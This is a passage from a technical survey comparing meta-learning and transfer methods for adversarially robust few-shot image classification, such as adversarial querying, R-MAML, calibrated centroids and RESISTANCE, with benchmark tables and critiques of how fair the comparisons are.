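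With a single inner step of size α, θ_adv is θ − α∇L(θ, attacked support) and θ_clean is θ − α∇L(θ, clean support). Step 4 tests θ_adv on clean images and θ_clean on attacked ones. Yin and colleagues hoped this would push θ towards a region of weights that suits both kinds of image.

The experiments used a small network with four convolutional layers. The table shows how it performed on 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks when FGSM had altered the test images at the larger of the two attack budgets.

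| Support set at test time | MAML | MAML-AD | ADML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 36.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% |
| 40% attacked | 43.1% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| All attacked | 45.5% | 52.1% | 55.3% |

With clean images throughout, the three methods scored 61.5%, 57.1% and 59.4%.

MAML-AD scored ten points higher with attacked images in the support set than with clean ones. Its resistance therefore depended partly on adapting to attacked images, which doesn't help a defender who has only clean examples of the new classes. ADML scored about the same with either support set because one half of its objective trains the starting weights to provide the resistance. In that half, θ_clean adapts to clean images and must then classify attacked ones.

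FGSM is a weak test, however. When Goldblum and colleagues reimplemented ADML and attacked it with twenty-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 18.5%, compared with 47.8% on clean images. ADML also takes a lot of computation to train, because every task needs two adaptations and attacks on both sets of images.

### Adversarial querying: attack the query images only

Adversarial querying keeps the useful half of ADML and drops the rest. It trains for the new-class objective directly, the one that takes the adversarial training objective and puts adapted weights in place of θ. A training step has four parts:

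1. Sample a task and adapt to its clean support images.
2. Hold the adapted weights fixed and run PGD on each query image, looking for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most.
3. Compute the adapted model's loss on the perturbed query images.
4. Trace that loss back through the adaptation to the starting weights, and update them to reduce it.

Step 2 attacks the adapted model because that is the model an attacker will face in use. Step 1 can use any adaptation method that gradients can pass through. ADML works only with MAML, but Goldblum and colleagues also applied adversarial querying to the three stronger few-shot methods. The table gives their 5-shot results under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

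| Method | MiniImagenet, clean | MiniImagenet, robust | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 52.04% | 27.99% | 63.53% | 40.11% |
| R2-D2 | 57.87% | 31.52% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.71% | 28.08% | 71.07% | 43.79% |

All of these robust scores were zero before. Clean accuracy on MiniImagenet fell by 15 to 18 points, about twice the average loss from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With a single example per class, the gain on MiniImagenet nearly disappeared. R2-D2 had the best robust accuracy at 20.6%, and the other two scored below the 20% expected from guessing. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, R2-D2 reached 32.3%.

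Adversarially queried R2-D2 is both more accurate and more robust than ADML, as Goldblum and colleagues say of their method, but part of that advantage comes from R2-D2 itself. When both methods used MAML on 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, adversarial querying was more accurate than ADML under attack (23.1% against 18.5%) but less accurate on clean images (33.5% against 47.8%).

Training against an attack of n steps multiplies the number of gradient steps by n + 1. Training time increased by less, and the increase varied with the method. Goldblum and colleagues trained each model for 60 epochs on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. At the speeds they report, a full run with the attack takes 3.9 hours instead of 2.8 for Prototypical Networks, 10.9 instead of 4.0 for R2-D2, and 93 instead of 20 for MetaOptNet, which has a larger network.

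They also tried to avoid this drawback by cleaning up images before an ordinarily trained R2-D2 model classified them. One method, DefenseGAN, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Another removes noise and then sharpens the image with a super-resolution network. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, DefenseGAN reached 28.1% robust accuracy and the super-resolution method reached 23.0%, compared with 44.8% for adversarial querying. Both also cut clean accuracy to 35.2%. Both methods did worse even though the generator and the super-resolution network had trained on all the CIFAR-100 classes, including those in the test tasks. Adding denoising layers to an adversarially queried network made almost no difference.

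Replacing the loss in step 3 with the TRADES loss gives limited control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, the best setting raised R2-D2's robust accuracy from 31.5% to 32.3% but lowered its clean accuracy from 57.9% to 51.5%. Doubling the weight on robustness from that setting reduced clean accuracy to 34.3% and robust accuracy to 22.0%.

### R-MAML: how much weight to give the attack

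Adversarial querying trains on attacked query images alone, which helps to explain its low clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues put the clean images back and gave the attack an adjustable weight in each loop. In their general objective, D is a task's support set, Q is its query set, and R is the adversarial loss, meaning the average loss after an attack has perturbed each image within the budget:

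min over θ of Σ [ L(θ′, Q) + γ_out R(θ′, Q) ]

A few gradient steps on L(θ, D) + γ_in R(θ, D), starting from θ, give the adapted weights θ′. The coefficient γ_in sets how much the attack counts during adaptation, and γ_out sets how much it counts in the outer loop. Setting both to zero gives ordinary MAML. Adversarial querying corresponds to setting γ_in to zero and making γ_out so large that the clean term no longer matters.

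The recommended form of R-MAML sets γ_in = 0 and uses a moderate γ_out. During meta-training, it takes five gradient steps on the clean support images, then attacks the query images using the adapted weights. It updates θ with the gradient of the clean query loss plus γ_out times the gradient of the adversarial query loss. Wang and colleagues searched over values of γ_out and chose 0.2, which gives the clean loss five times the weight of the adversarial loss.

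They then tried two ways to save time. The first replaces the multi-step attack used in training with a single FGSM-style step from a random starting point. The second adapts only the last layer to each task, which is known as ANIL (almost no inner loop). The table compares these on 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet tasks, using a four-layer network attacked by ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 2/255. Even ordinary MAML keeps some accuracy when perturbations are this small.

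| Method | Clean | Robust | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.2% | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| R-MAML, ten-step training attack | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| R-MAML, one-step training attack | 40.8% | 23.0% | 44 |
| R-MAML, last layer only | 37.5% | 22.7% | 36 |

R-MAML scored two points lower than adversarial querying in robust accuracy and eleven points higher in clean accuracy. The one-step attack made training almost as fast as ordinary MAML without reducing robustness. One-step training showed no sign of catastrophic overfitting, its usual danger, either here or on CIFAR-FS at 8/255, where this version of R-MAML scored 32.6% on 5-shot tasks. Wang and colleagues used the one-step version in their later experiments.

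They used unlabelled images to try to beat adversarial querying on robust accuracy as well. The TRADES penalty can use such images because it compares a network's predictions for an image and its attacked version, which requires no labels. With TRADES as R and no extra images, clean accuracy was 39.1% and robust accuracy was 23.6%. Adding as many unlabelled ImageNet photographs as there are images in MiniImagenet raised robust accuracy to 25.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 37.1%.

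The last addition was a contrastive loss, which trains a network to give similar features to different versions of one image and dissimilar features to different images. The versions may be crops, rotations or, in this case, adversarial examples. If s is the similarity between two versions of an image, and the s′ are its similarities to other images, the loss for that pair is

−log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σ exp(s′/τ)) ]

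where the constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Take τ = 0.5 and a single other image. If an image has similarity 0.9 to its attacked version and 0.1 to the other image, the loss is about 0.18. If the attack has moved the features so far that these similarities are the other way round, the loss is about 1.78. Training therefore pulls the features of an attacked image back towards those of the original.

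With this loss, R-MAML reached 38.6% clean and 26.8% robust accuracy, ahead of adversarial querying on both. Its lead in robustness depends on the contrastive loss and the unlabelled images, because the versions without them scored 23.0% and 23.6%, below the 24.9% of adversarial querying. On a deeper network, ResNet-18, the contrastive version scored 21.5% under attack and adversarial querying 20.1%, little better than guessing. Its lead in robustness was also small on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks at 8/255, at 35.3% against 34.0%, though it was almost six points more accurate on clean images.

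### Robustness comes from the outer loop

Both groups tested whether it helps to also attack the support images, either in meta-training or when the model adapts to new classes. The next table gives Goldblum and colleagues' results for MAML on 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. "Adversarial adaptation" means fine-tuning on support images altered by seven-step PGD.

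| Meta-training | Standard adaptation | Adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 60.25% / 0.03% | 32.45% / 1.55% |
| ADML | 47.75% / 18.49% | 47.27% / 20.23% |
| Attack on query images | 33.45% / 23.07% | 33.03% / 23.29% |
| Attack on query and support images | 29.98% / 22.55% | 30.44% / 23.03% |
| Attack on query images, last layer only | 40.06% / 25.15% | 39.94% / 25.32% |

Putting the attack in the outer loop of meta-training raised robust accuracy by 23 points. Adversarial adaptation added at most two points, regardless of the starting weights. Attacking the support images as well during meta-training brought no gain.

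Wang and colleagues found much the same on 1-shot tasks at 2/255. Adversarial adaptation changed R-MAML's robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5% and its clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. They also meta-trained a version with the attack in both loops, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the outer-loop version at every test budget up to 10/255.

They then looked for differences inside the network by searching for the change to an input image that would most strongly activate a given neuron. In ordinary MAML the patterns looked like noise, but in both robust versions they followed the outlines and colours of objects, which other researchers had found to be typical of robust networks. The patterns hardly changed when the robust model adapted to a new task. This fits the other results, although pictures from a few neurons are weak evidence by themselves.

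The last row of the table is the most direct evidence about which part of the model makes it robust. A model that retrains only its last layer can't change its features during adaptation, yet it had higher robust accuracy than one that retrained everything (25.2% against 23.1%) and was 6.6 points more accurate on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues connect this with earlier work on transfer learning, which found that retraining the early layers of a robust network makes it less robust. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, freezing the features left robust accuracy almost unchanged (22.7% against 22.9%) but lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Both groups therefore found that a model loses little or no robustness when its features stay fixed, though their results for clean accuracy conflict.

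Adapting the last layer adds little robustness if an attack can move the features far. A linear last layer multiplies the features by a weight vector w to get a score, so an attack that moves the features by a distance of at most r can change the score by at most r times the length of w. Suppose w has length 2 and an image scores 1 above the threshold for its class. If the features are steady, with r = 0.1, the score can drop by at most 0.2 and the classification doesn't change. If they are fragile, with r = 3, the score can drop by 6, which is enough to put the image below the threshold. Shrinking w does not help, because it shrinks the image's score along with the possible drop. A new last layer could favour directions in which the features are steadier, but it would have to identify them from five images per class.

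*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* analyzes a general version of this arrangement mathematically. It assumes, among other things, that the training tasks and the new task can share a single set of features, with a separate linear predictor on top for each task. For certain loss functions, it bounds how far the robust error on the new task can exceed the best achievable. Whether real classes share features in this way has to be tested by experiment, and probably depends on how much the new classes resemble the old ones.

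On Omniglot, a MAML model meta-trained with attacks on both support and query images scored 77.7% under attack after standard adaptation and 95.7% after adversarial adaptation. Meta-training can produce starting weights that need attacked examples to become robust, as MAML-AD's scores also suggested. This dependence was only a disadvantage, because adversarial querying reached 95.9% with clean support images.

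The choice of last layer also affects robustness. Goldblum and colleagues gave three methods the same R2-D2 feature network and trained each with adversarial querying. On 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, ridge regression reached 31.5% robust accuracy, Prototypical Networks 28.4% and the support vector machine 24.7%. With ordinary training, the ridge regression and support vector machine versions had both reached about 73% accuracy on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to the last layer. However, the training signal reaches the features through the last layer, so each method learned different features, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the last layer itself.

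These tests show that a few adaptation steps add little robustness on new classes. In all of them the attacker used the same kind of perturbation as in meta-training, so they don't show how much those steps could help against a new kind of attack.

### The two methods at the same budget

In *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared adversarial querying and R-MAML with their own method, which does not use meta-learning, at 8/255 on both datasets. Their method beat the other two. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under twenty-step PGD on 5-shot tasks. The first two networks have four convolutional layers each, with 64 channels per layer in the first and 512 in the second, and ResNet-12 is deeper.

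| Network | MiniImagenet, adversarial querying | MiniImagenet, R-MAML | CIFAR-FS, adversarial querying | CIFAR-FS, R-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, 64 channels | 50.1% / 28.2% | 50.8% / 34.2% | 57.6% / 39.6% | 52.8% / 32.7% |
| Four layers, 512 channels | 48.0% / 27.4% | 51.6% / 36.1% | 60.1% / 39.3% | 59.3% / 34.2% |
| ResNet-12 | 64.5% / 30.8% | 62.8% / 45.8% | 65.8% / 44.0% | 65.6% / 34.8% |

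R-MAML was more robust on MiniImagenet by 6 to 15 points, and adversarial querying was more robust on CIFAR-FS by 5 to 9 points, so neither is better in general. The CIFAR-FS result contradicts Wang and colleagues, who found R-MAML slightly ahead on that dataset.

R-MAML's highest score, 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, looks doubtful because the same network scored 44.8% under FGSM. Twenty steps of PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as one step of FGSM. Since they didn't, the PGD attack probably failed to find the worst-case perturbations, and the true robust accuracy is lower.

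Dong and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other. This is harder than testing on new classes from the same dataset because the images differ in size and style as well as subject. After meta-training on MiniImagenet, adversarial querying scored 37.3% under attack on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, while R-MAML scored 15.0%, which is worse than guessing. When the datasets were swapped, R-MAML did better, scoring 25.8% against 18.8% for adversarial querying. Dong and colleagues suspect that meta-training on so many tasks from one source makes the features too specific to that source. This would make both methods less useful when a defender's new classes come from a different kind of image, such as medical scans when the training images were everyday photographs.

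### Later methods

Several later methods address this weakness. Kim, Ha and Hwang (2022), in *Few-shot Transferable Robust Representation Learning via Bilevel Attacks*, meta-train without class labels so that the features depend less on the training classes. Their method alters the same images in two different ways, for example by cropping or recolouring them, and takes inner gradient steps on the feature network with each altered set. It then attacks both versions of every image with perturbations chosen to make the image harder to tell apart from the others. The outer loop updates the network so that the two attacked versions get matching features.

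This puts attack generation back in the inner loop, but for a different purpose than in ADML. Kim and colleagues use it to produce a more varied pair of adversarial examples for the outer loop, which still does the robust training. They report that the method clearly outperforms earlier combinations of meta-learning and adversarial training on few-shot tasks from unfamiliar domains. A revised version of the work, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Robust Representations via Multi-view Consistency*, uses two encoders and explicitly criticizes its predecessors for failing to carry their robustness over to unseen domains and tasks.

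A different approach combines meta-learning with ordinary adversarial training. In *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) compared the features that each produces. Training on small tasks, as in adversarial querying, often split a class into several clusters, some of which overlapped with other classes, so even a weak attack could push an image across a class boundary. Training on all the base classes at once produced more distinct clusters, so it took a stronger attack to push an image across.

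Their method, RESISTANCE, trains one network of each kind in parallel. The first uses a variant of adversarial querying with class averages, and the second uses TRADES. A third set of weights, θ_u, follows a running average of the two:

θ_u ← β θ_u + (1 − β) [ γ θ_s + (1 − γ) θ_c ]

Here θ_s are the weights of the network that trains on small tasks, and θ_c are those of the classifier for all base classes. β sets how slowly the average moves, and γ sets how much each network contributes. If β = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, each update keeps 90% of the old average and adds 5% from each network. Every so often, the method copies θ_u back into both networks so that they don't drift too far apart for their average to be useful.

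RESISTANCE also keeps the two networks in balance by starting their attacks on a class from a shared perturbation, which disturbs the features of all three models, and by giving a lower learning rate to whichever network is currently more robust. At test time, it fits a simple logistic regression to the support images, using the features from θ_u. In line with the earlier ablations, it therefore does all its adversarial training before adaptation and then fits only a new last layer. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods.

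In *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs*, Yang, Liu and Wei start with a model that has general pre-training and add LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that take little compute to train. They meta-train a pool of LoRAs at several levels of robustness, perturbing both the input images and the model's weight matrices. For a new task, the method merges LoRAs from the pool. Adaptation therefore plays a larger role than in adversarial querying or R-MAML because it affects which kind of robustness the model uses, but the LoRAs acquire that robustness during meta-training.

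## Does this beat ordinary adversarial training followed by transfer?

If a few-shot classifier's robustness comes from features it learned before it was trained on the new classes, training on thousands of small tasks may be unnecessary. A developer could run ordinary adversarial training on all the base classes (those with plenty of data), freeze the features, and fit a new last layer to the few images of each new class. This method, called robust transfer, is the obvious alternative to adversarial querying and R-MAML. Researchers who compared it with these methods have reached opposite conclusions.

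### The first comparison

Goldblum and colleagues took the feature network of each few-shot method and trained it on all the base classes together, using seven-step PGD. They then fitted new classes with the method's own procedure. This version had the same network and last layer as the meta-learned version, and differed only in how the features were trained. The table gives accuracy on 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, first on clean images and then under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

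| Method | Adversarial querying | Robust transfer |
|---|---|---|
| R2-D2 | 57.87% / 31.52% | 39.13% / 25.33% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.71% / 28.08% | 50.23% / 22.45% |
| Prototypical Networks | 52.04% / 27.99% | 31.14% / 22.31% |
| MAML | 33.45% / 23.07% | 32.79% / 18.03% |

Querying was 5 to 6 points more robust than transfer with every method, and 4 to 11 points more robust on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks. Transfer was slightly more robust only with Prototypical Networks on 1-shot MiniImagenet, where both scores were below chance. A stronger attack, which restarted PGD from 20 random points, widened the gap for R2-D2 on 5-shot MiniImagenet, where robust accuracy was 30.31% with querying and 19.75% with transfer.

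The clean accuracy of the transferred networks is suspiciously low, though. R2-D2 scored 73.02% with ordinary meta-training and 39.13% with robust transfer, a drop of 34 points. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by much less. Goldblum and colleagues combined common settings for PGD training with those that earlier work had used for meta-learning, and did not search for good ones, so the transfer baseline may have been poorly trained.

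### The calibrated nearest-centroid method

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, reversed the result with a better version of robust transfer. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Run adversarial training on the base classes, with seven-step PGD at 8/255.
2. Keep a running average of the feature extractor's weights during training, and use this average afterwards.
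3. Discard the last layer and freeze the features.
4. Compute a centroid, a typical point in feature space, for each new class, and assign each test image to the nearest one, as Prototypical Networks do.

The running average in step 2 resembles the one in RESISTANCE but follows a single network, and each training step contributes a thousandth of the new value. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of training and acts like an ensemble of the networks from the last few thousand steps, while taking little compute.

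Step 4 deals with a weakness of small support sets. A single photograph of a new class may be unusual, and a centroid based on it alone would then be in the wrong place. The method corrects for this with the average features of similar base classes:

μⱼ = [ zⱼ + Σ μᵢᵇ ] / (m + 1), summing over the base classes i in Sⱼ

The vector zⱼ holds the features of the support image, μᵢᵇ is the average for base class i, and Sⱼ is the set of the m base classes whose averages are closest to zⱼ. Subramanya and Pirsiavash use m = 2. Suppose an image has features (9, 3) and its two nearest base classes have averages (6, 6) and (3, 6). The centroid is (18/3, 15/3) = (6, 5). If a class has several support images, the method computes one centroid for each and averages them. Base classes therefore have two-thirds of the weight in the final centroid whether the new class has one example or five.

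The method takes the square root of every feature beforehand, which brings the distribution closer to a bell curve. It also scales all vectors to the same length, so the nearest vector is the one pointing in the most similar direction.

The recipe doesn't include adversarial training on the new classes. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried that separately by training a linear last layer on PGD versions of the support images, and 1-shot robust accuracy fell slightly, from 19.6% to 19.0% or less. Robust accuracy fell more when they retrained more of the network. In 5-shot tasks, it dropped from 30.6% to 28.3% when they unfroze the last block of a ResNet-18, and to 25.7% when they also unfroze the block before it.

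### The reversal

The next table gives clean and robust accuracy on 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks, with robust accuracy again measured under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. The ResNet-12 row comes from a shorter version of the work, *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer* (2022). Both transfer columns use weight averaging.

| Network | Adversarial querying | Transfer, linear layer | Transfer, calibrated centroids |
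|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.32% / 32.18% | 61.35% / 30.63% | 61.30% / 33.41% |
| ResNet-12 | 69.69% / 35.55% | 65.83% / 35.29% | 66.48% / 38.83% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 57.11% / 33.62% | 62.93% / 30.52% | 63.60% / 36.06% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% / 33.62% | 72.11% / 32.29% | 70.13% / 35.40% |
| DenseNet121 | 56.65% / 17.77% | 57.45% / 27.89% | 58.59% / 32.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.97% / 16.69% | 59.84% / 27.11% | 60.92% / 33.87% |

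The centroid method is the most robust on every network, but its lead over querying ranges from 1.2 points on ResNet-18 to 17.2 on DenseNet161. The plain linear layer is less robust than querying on every network except the two DenseNets.

With one example per class on MiniImagenet, querying scores higher than the centroid method on WideResNet-28-10, by 23.81% to 22.91%. The centroid method scores higher on the other five networks, but its best score is only 25.3%. Neither approach offers much protection at this budget.

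Subramanya and Pirsiavash repeated the 5-shot test on three other datasets with ResNet-18. The centroid method scored 4.9 points higher than querying on CIFAR-FS and 0.9 points higher on TieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 351 base classes. The gap was widest on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, where the centroid method scored 44.33% and querying scored 37.10%. New bird species look much like the base species, so the base-class averages are probably a good guide to where the new centroids should be.

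They also compared their method with R-MAML under the conditions Wang and colleagues had used. On 1-shot MiniImagenet tasks at 2/255, the centroid method reached 30.77% robust accuracy with the four-layer network, four points more than the best version of R-MAML, without using R-MAML's unlabelled images. R-MAML scored slightly higher on 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks at 8/255, where its contrastive version reached 29.33% and the centroid method 28.22%.

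### What the lead depends on

The centroid method differs from the transfer baseline of Goldblum and colleagues in several ways, including weight averaging and a new kind of last layer. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested these two changes separately on ResNet-18. The table shows robust accuracy on 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks.

| Method | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
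| Transfer, linear layer | 27.96% | 30.63% |
| Transfer, calibrated centroids | 30.42% | 33.41% |
| Transfer, distribution calibration | 13.97% | 19.49% |
| Adversarial querying | 32.18% | 31.37% |

Each change adds about two and a half to three points, and transfer beats querying only with both changes. Without weight averaging, the centroid method scores 30.42%, nearly two points below querying.

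This is not an unfair advantage, because querying gains less from weight averaging. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash added averaging to querying, 5-shot robust accuracy fell by 0.8 points and 1-shot accuracy rose by 0.2. They tested this only on ResNet-18, so averaging might still help querying on other networks.

None of the published comparisons tests querying with centroids, however. The calibrated classifier needs only frozen features and base-class averages, and a network trained by querying can supply both. If centroids added as much to querying as they did to transfer, querying would score almost 35% on ResNet-18, again the highest score. They might add less, because an average poorly describes a class that training on small tasks has split into several clusters.

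It is also unclear whether both methods were tuned equally. Subramanya and Pirsiavash implemented querying according to its published guidelines, but for their own method they tried several values of m and kept the best. They plotted the effect of m on clean accuracy using test tasks, and choosing a setting on test tasks tends to inflate a method's results slightly. Their error margins of about half a point cover only the random choice of test tasks, and a second training run could give a different result. The 1.2-point lead on ResNet-18 is too small to rule out tuning or chance as the cause.

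Distribution calibration, the third row of the table, is the older technique behind the centroid method. It uses base-class statistics to generate many artificial feature vectors for each new class, then trains a logistic regression classifier on them. This improved 1-shot clean accuracy by about two points but cut 5-shot robust accuracy to 19.49%, compared with 33.41% for centroids on the same frozen features. A badly chosen last layer can evidently lose much of the robustness that the features provide. The artificial vectors have no underlying images to attack, so the classifier can't be trained on attacked versions of them. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that it therefore places its boundaries to suit clean features.

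### Network size and training time

Larger networks helped transfer more than they helped meta-learning in these experiments. In the 1-shot comparison at 2/255, replacing the four-layer network with ResNet-18 raised the centroid method from 30.77% to 35.59%, while the best version of R-MAML fell from 26.81% to 21.47%. On DenseNet161, querying classified 56% of clean images correctly but only 16.69% of attacked ones, which is worse than guessing.

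Subramanya and Pirsiavash report difficulty scaling up meta-learning with PGD. The DenseNet scores may therefore reflect training that went wrong, and better settings might raise them. This makes the 17-point gap weak evidence about the method itself, though a developer would still have to find those settings. In later experiments, training on small tasks did benefit from a larger network.

Querying and transfer took similar amounts of training time in total, about 100 hours and 90 hours, with WideResNet-28-10 on four TITAN RTX graphics cards. Querying took 1.7 hours per epoch and transfer only 0.36, but querying ran for 60 epochs and transfer for 250.

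Transfer saves more training time when a developer needs classifiers for several kinds of task. Dong and colleagues point out that meta-learning normally trains separate models for 1-shot and 5-shot tasks, whereas one transferred network can handle both. If each querying model took 100 hours to train, the two would take 200 hours, compared with 90 for transfer.

Robust transfer can also use any training method that works for ordinary classifiers. Subramanya and Pirsiavash replaced PGD training with interval bound propagation, which calculates how far every value inside the network could move under any allowed perturbation. This can prove that no allowed perturbation will change a given prediction. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks with perturbations of up to 8/255, the classifier was provably correct on 23.25% of test images. That is barely above guessing, and clean accuracy was only 37.7%, but PGD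 training offers no such guarantee.

### The same baseline in three sets of experiments

Dong and colleagues (2022) also trained on all the base classes at once and found a much larger advantage for transfer. Their full method adds three components to adversarial training. An auxiliary classifier learns to tell from the features whether an image has been attacked, which makes the features carry that information. A weighting scheme gives more importance to images on which the attack fools the network quickly or raises the loss most. A small network called a purifier moves the features of attacked images back towards those of the clean originals. During testing, the attacker could also compute gradients through the purifier.

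These additions account for little of the advantage. On 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks with ResNet-12, adversarial querying reached 30.80% robust accuracy, adversarial training followed by a simple comparison with class averages reached 47.41%, and the full method reached 50.71%.

Three groups have tested robust transfer and adversarial querying with ResNet-12 on the same benchmark, using the same budget and twenty PGD steps. The table gives clean and robust accuracy.

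| Work | Last layer for transfer | Robust transfer | Adversarial querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | Support vector machine | 50.23% / 22.45% | 60.71% / 28.08% |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | Linear layer | 65.83% / 35.29% | 69.69% / 35.55% |
| Dong and colleagues (2022) | Class averages | 60.65% / 47.41% | 64.47% / 30.80% |

Querying beats transfer by 5.6 points in the first row, ties with it in the second and trails it by 16.6 in the third. Querying's robust accuracy varies by less than eight points across the three groups, while transfer's varies by 25. The groups therefore disagree mostly about how robust ordinary adversarial training can make the features, and the lowest estimate comes from the group that proposed querying.

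Differences in setup could explain some of this. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained for 250 epochs with weight averaging and DropBlock regularisation, while Dong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a lower learning rate. No experiment isolates the cause. Since the same basic method can score 22% or 47%, beating another group's published baseline by a few points is very weak evidence that a new method is better.

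Weak testing does not explain the high scores for transfer, which stayed high when Dong and colleagues ran AutoAttack in their 2024 work on RESISTANCE. On 5-shot MiniImagenet tasks with ResNet-12, their 2022 method fell only from 50.71% to 47.59%, while adversarial querying fell from 30.80% to 25.72% and R-MAML from 45.78% to 36.12%. A method listed as ST, apparently the recipe of Subramanya and Pirsiavash, scored 45.23%. The clean and PGD scores for both meta-learning methods match those from 2022, so the networks were probably the same, and this is not an independent repeat of the comparison.

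Transfer also did better when the new classes were less similar to the training classes. FC100 splits CIFAR-100 so that each group of related classes, such as the trees, is used only for training or only for testing. On its 5-shot tasks with ResNet-12, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.13% for querying, 28.33% for ST and 30.98% for the 2022 method.

Newer meta-learning compares better with transfer when the test images come from a different dataset than the training images. The label-free method of Kim and colleagues, trained on MiniImagenet and tested on 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, scored 43.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.03% for the 2022 transfer method and 30.97% for adversarial querying. From CIFAR-FS to MiniImagenet, transfer scored higher, with 30.17% to 26.92% for Kim and colleagues' method.

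### A closer match

The RESISTANCE experiments also include the closest thing to a like-for-like test. Dong and colleagues trained one network on small tasks and another to classify all the base classes, then tested each separately. Both networks were trained with a TRADES-style loss and the same sampled images, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and both used a logistic regression classifier for the new classes. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-FS.

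| Network | Training | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Small tasks | 49.97% / 30.88% | 68.57% / 45.65% |
| ResNet-18 | All base classes | 47.37% / 32.17% | 66.15% / 48.81% |
| ResNet-34 | Small tasks | 52.19% / 34.03% | 72.44% / 49.85% |
| ResNet-34 | All base classes | 50.07% / 36.71% | 69.92% / 53.61% |

Training on all the base classes gave 1.3 to 3.8 points more robust accuracy, while training on small tasks gave 2.1 to 2.6 points more clean accuracy. So with most other factors held equal, the large gaps in either direction shrink to a modest trade-off. Both kinds of training worked better with the larger network, which suggests that network size is not in itself an obstacle to meta-learning.

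Combining the two also works better than using either alone. RESISTANCE, which averages the weights of one learner of each kind, reached 74.83% clean and 58.76% robust accuracy on the 5-shot tasks with the smaller ResNet-12. To check whether any pair of networks would do as well, Dong and colleagues tested pairs of the same kind. Two learners trained on small tasks reached 46.33% robust accuracy, and two trained on all the base classes reached 51.17%. Training on small tasks therefore seems to add something that ordinary adversarial training lacks, even though it gives less robustness by itself. This is better evidence for meta-learning than its early gains over a weak baseline, although it comes from a single group and a single dataset.

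### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair comparison would start both methods from the same network and base images, with the same loss, training attack and total computing time. Matching the number of epochs would not be enough, because an epoch of querying can take almost five times as long. Both methods should be able to use weight averaging and any type of final layer, including calibrated centroids. Each should also get the same number of tuning attempts, on validation classes that appear in neither training nor testing.

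The comparison would need to cover several training runs, because existing error margins mostly reflect variation in the choice of test tasks. AutoAttack should target the complete adapted classifier, including any centroids or purifier it uses. The new classes should include some from unfamiliar kinds of images, because the ranking of methods can change on such images.

Large pretrained models raise the standard for both methods. The experiments so far start from random weights and learn from at most a few hundred base classes, but developers can now start with a model trained on a vast range of images. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) adapts a model pretrained on images and text by learning prompts, which are small sets of extra inputs. After training on 16 ImageNet images per class, or 1.25% of that dataset, the method averaged 48.18% clean and 25.06%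 robust accuracy across other datasets. An earlier prompt method, AdvVP, reached 41.96% and 12.97% with the same amount of data. Because this comparison is between two ways of learning prompts, it doesn't show whether meta-learning would improve the results. Testing that would require running meta-learning and ordinary adversarial training from the same pretrained weights, with the same small set of trainable parameters.

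## Can a model learn to adapt to a kind of attack it has never seen?

Adversarial training protects a network against the perturbations it trains on, but much less reliably against other kinds. In *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested an adversarially trained digit classifier that got 96.4% of images right under PGD but 52.6% under JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 57.7% under PGD and 12.6% under AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise.

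Part of the explanation is geometric. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. This moves the image a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of at most 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. Switching a single number from 0 to 1 moves the image a distance of only 1, but that change is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. Training at that budget therefore never includes such a change, even though it is smaller in ℓ2 distance than the largest change the budget allows.

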